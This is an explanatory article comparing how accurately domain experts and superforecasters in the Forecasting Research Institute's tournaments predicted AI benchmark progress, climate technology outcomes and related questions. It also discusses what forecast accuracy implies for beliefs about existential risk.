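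The specialists' median date for "advanced AI" was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. To qualify, a single system has to pass four tests, and current systems probably pass two of them. GPT-4 scored close to expert level across many subjects on MMLU in 2023, which is good evidence that today's stronger models can answer questions competently in different fields. They can almost certainly solve interview-level programming problems too, since developers now give them much harder work.

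The other two tests are harder to judge from ordinary use. In a two-hour Turing test with a determined questioner, a model could reveal that it is a machine by answering too quickly or showing too much knowledge as easily as by making a mistake. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test measures how fast the system learns, so a high score after thousands of hours of practice would not count.

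## Were the experts more accurate than the superforecasters?

The experts were more accurate about AI, but not overall. FRI found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups on the 38 resolved questions.

### The scores on all 38 questions

FRI reports accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores varied among participants. The most accurate group in the XPT scored 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the most accurate group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time. The gap was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

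The groups may still have differed in skill. With only 38 questions, several of them on closely related subjects, the comparison could miss a modest difference. The domain experts' average also combines AI specialists' forecasts on AI with climate specialists' forecasts on climate, so it could resemble the superforecasters' average even if the two sets of specialists had very different track records.

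Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, equivalent to the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of the gap may reflect the time XPT participants spent on the exercise and what they learned from teammates.

### Why simple rules did so well

Individual forecasters in the XPT did not beat either of two simple baselines. The no-change baseline keeps each quantity at its present value, and the trend baseline extends its recent trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

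When events are unlikely, someone who always forecasts 0% can score better than someone who gives the correct probabilities. Suppose ten unrelated disasters each have a 2% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and in that case a forecast of 0% for all ten scores better than the correct forecast of 2%. The correct forecast would reliably score better only over a much longer series of questions. Three years without such disasters are therefore weak evidence against the participants' judgement.

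The no-change rule did badly on AI benchmarks because scores rose quickly. Applied to MATH just after Google announced Minerva, it would have forecast a best score of 50.3% for the end of 2024, about 30 points below the experts' median and further below the result. The trend rule is harder to apply because the record had barely moved before Minerva. A straight line from about 7% in January 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022 rises by roughly 2.5 points a month and reaches 100% in early 2024, which is about as good as the experts' forecast or better, depending on which final score one accepts. A line that stops the day before Google's announcement is flat and useless as a forecast. The baselines' good results over all 38 questions therefore do not show that a simple rule would have forecast AI progress reliably.

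Taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. FRI found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

A median works well when people make errors in opposite directions. If five people forecast 70, 80, 85, 95 and 99 and the result is 90, their average error is 9.8 points, but the median is only 5 points off. If they forecast 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85, their average error is 16 points and the median is 15 points off, because all five were too low. The AI forecasts were closer to the second case. Both groups' medians were too low on all four of the AI outcomes that FRI reports, and averaging the forecasts within each group would not have fixed that.

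### How much is the experts' lead on AI worth?

The experts' lead on AI could easily be too small to detect in an average over 38 questions. If they had been a full standard deviation ahead on the four reported AI outcomes and level on the other 34, their average lead would have been 4/38, or about 0.11 standard deviations, which is smaller than the gap that FRI found to be insignificant. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, which would reduce their average lead further.

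To measure the lead on AI alone, one can divide the probability the experts gave each outcome by the probability the superforecasters gave it. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other.

| Outcome | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|
| MATH | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

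2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

Someone who began undecided between the two groups' forecasts would then be more than 98% confident in the experts'. But the outcomes were not independent, and one good guess about language models would have been enough to do well on all four. If they amount to a single test, the evidence is about as strong as one typical ratio, roughly 3 to 1, and the same person would end up about 74% confident. The right ratio is between 3 and 65, probably much nearer to 3.

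Even if the outcomes were independent, 65 to 1 would be too generous to the experts. FRI's benchmark figures seem to include the probability of every higher score, so the experts get credit for expecting even more progress than occurred. On this measure, someone who had been certain of a perfect score on every test would beat everyone. A fairer comparison would use only the probability of the actual score. If the two groups' forecasts for each benchmark were bell curves of equal width, the combined ratio, including the Olympiad, would then fall to about 21 to 1.

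The experts' figures also come from so few people that replacing one or two could change any of these ratios. The experts probably forecast AI better than the superforecasters in 2022, but we can't conclude from these four outcomes that they would do so again.

### Why did the experts come closer on AI?

Hearing about Minerva sooner probably explains much of the experts' early lead on MATH, but it doesn't explain the final results well. By October, Minerva had been public for almost four months, and the superforecasters still gave the eventual score less than half the probability that the experts did. The experts' biggest relative lead was on the Olympiad, where there had been no comparable breakthrough. Private knowledge of GPT-4 could have helped some experts on MMLU, although the one participant known to have seen its score skipped the question.

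Another possibility is that the tournament attracted experts who already expected rapid progress. Their closer ties to effective altruism make this plausible. AI researchers in general have not consistently expected such progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The survey shows that working in AI was not enough to foresee how fast it would improve. But XPT participants answered different questions, so the survey can't show how far selection raised their forecasts.

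The forecasts for the four outcomes show little sign that the experts' lead came from detailed knowledge of which results were within reach. Both groups thought that the QuALITY result was the most likely and the Olympiad gold the least likely, and they differed only on the order of MATH and MMLU. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which looks like greater confidence in AI progress as a whole. That confidence may itself have come from knowing the field, since anyone who followed language models closely in 2022 had good reason to expect more progress.

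The experts may also have had a general tendency to expect fast technical change, whatever the technology. FRI's results on climate technology are the best available test of this idea:

| Outcome in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

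Hydrogen cost more than twice what the experts had forecast. Their figure for carbon capture was 60 times too high, while the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts on these questions were climate specialists, not AI specialists. But in both fields, the specialists expected faster progress in their own technology than the superforecasters did. They were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters when progress was surprisingly fast and less accurate when it was surprisingly slow. If AI had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters could have looked like the better judges of AI.

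Two climate outcomes are weak evidence. Hydrogen production and carbon capture depend partly on construction, subsidies and customers, while a laboratory can raise an AI benchmark score without any of these. Specialists could therefore be right to expect fast progress in AI even if it was wrong to expect it in climate technology.

Other XPT forecasts are consistent with both a general tendency among experts to give higher forecasts and an effect of knowing about AI. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* shows that the median spending forecast among all experts was also higher than the superforecasters'. Most of those experts worked outside AI, so many non-specialists probably expected more growth than the superforecasters did, although some may have learned from AI specialists on their teams. But on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, the median for all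 experts was much closer to the superforecasters' than to the AI specialists'. Either the specialists' knowledge or their reasons for choosing the field made them more confident than other experts.

The climate results are a good reason to doubt that the experts' lead on AI came mainly from knowing more, but they do not rule it out.

### Has the pattern continued?

FRI has since begun a much larger study of AI forecasts, LEAP, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts, from industry, universities and other institutions, make forecasts every month. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and the public. Its experts are not the ones who took part in the XPT, so LEAP can show whether experts as a group are still more accurate than superforecasters, but not whether the individual XPT experts are.

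LEAP's experts have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their late-2025 forecasts of the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that the problem set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct solutions, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. Ability therefore improved less than the score did, but the score still reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

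The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters usually made similar forecasts. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, as in the XPT, but the gap was smaller. Profession seems to have little effect on the experts' forecasts. In the first three surveys, FRI compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If technical knowledge of AI strongly affected these forecasts, the computer scientists' forecasts should have differed clearly from the economists'.

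Todd's comparison of October 2026 also found that experts had underestimated the speed of AI progress and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd is a LEAP panellist and included his own forecasts, most of which he judged better than average. He did not apply a formal scoring rule, and several of his examples come from the same surge in AI abilities. His comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the XPT result than a full scoring of LEAP would be.

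Even a relatively optimistic panellist could badly underestimate progress. In 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a separate survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group's forecasts were about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. They were forecasting no more than about a year ahead, which is easier than the two years or more that XPT participants faced.

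More recently, superforecasters have come to expect AI progress about as early as the experts do, and on some questions earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026, which included questions about the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a given success rate. The median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Among scenarios in which AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it was also slightly earlier, 2047 compared with 2050.

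The experts' median forecast of the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. Both groups therefore seem to have underestimated progress again, this time by almost the same amount.

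The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts. LEAP participants rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. This would be expected if the superforecasters were good at learning from evidence but had started with too little knowledge of AI. It also makes the experts' lead in 2022 a poor guide to which group's current forecasts are better.

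### Accuracy and beliefs about existential risk

The XPT's organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would help settle a much larger disagreement about the risk of human extinction. In July 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%, and that the groups differed most on AI. If the more accurate forecasters had mostly been on one side, that would have been a reason to take that side more seriously.

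The experts were not more accurate than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of several long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's overall accuracy scores therefore support neither people worried about AI nor people who think the worry is exaggerated.

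Forecasting skill could still be relevant to judging existential risk despite a correlation near zero. Accuracy over 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation of that size is on the edge of statistical significance, so FRI could easily have missed it.

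The overall score also combines largely unrelated subjects. Someone who foresaw AI progress but wrongly expected cheap hydrogen could score as average. A correlation between accuracy on the AI questions and beliefs about AI risk would be more informative, but it would be even noisier because so few AI outcomes have resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

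Even an excellent record on benchmark questions would not show that a forecaster was right about risk, because a person can expect AI to improve very quickly and still believe that people will keep it under control. The underestimates of AI progress matter to the argument about risk because faster progress makes some dangerous outcomes possible sooner. But none of the benchmark questions tested whether powerful systems would be safe.

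When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored participants against real events in 2025, it found no tendency for the more accurate ones to give lower estimates of risk. In 2023, before it could compare the forecasts with outcomes, FRI had measured how well participants predicted other people's answers. It reported that in both groups, those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. That result pointed towards lower risk, but predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting events, and it may come more easily to people whose own views are close to the median.
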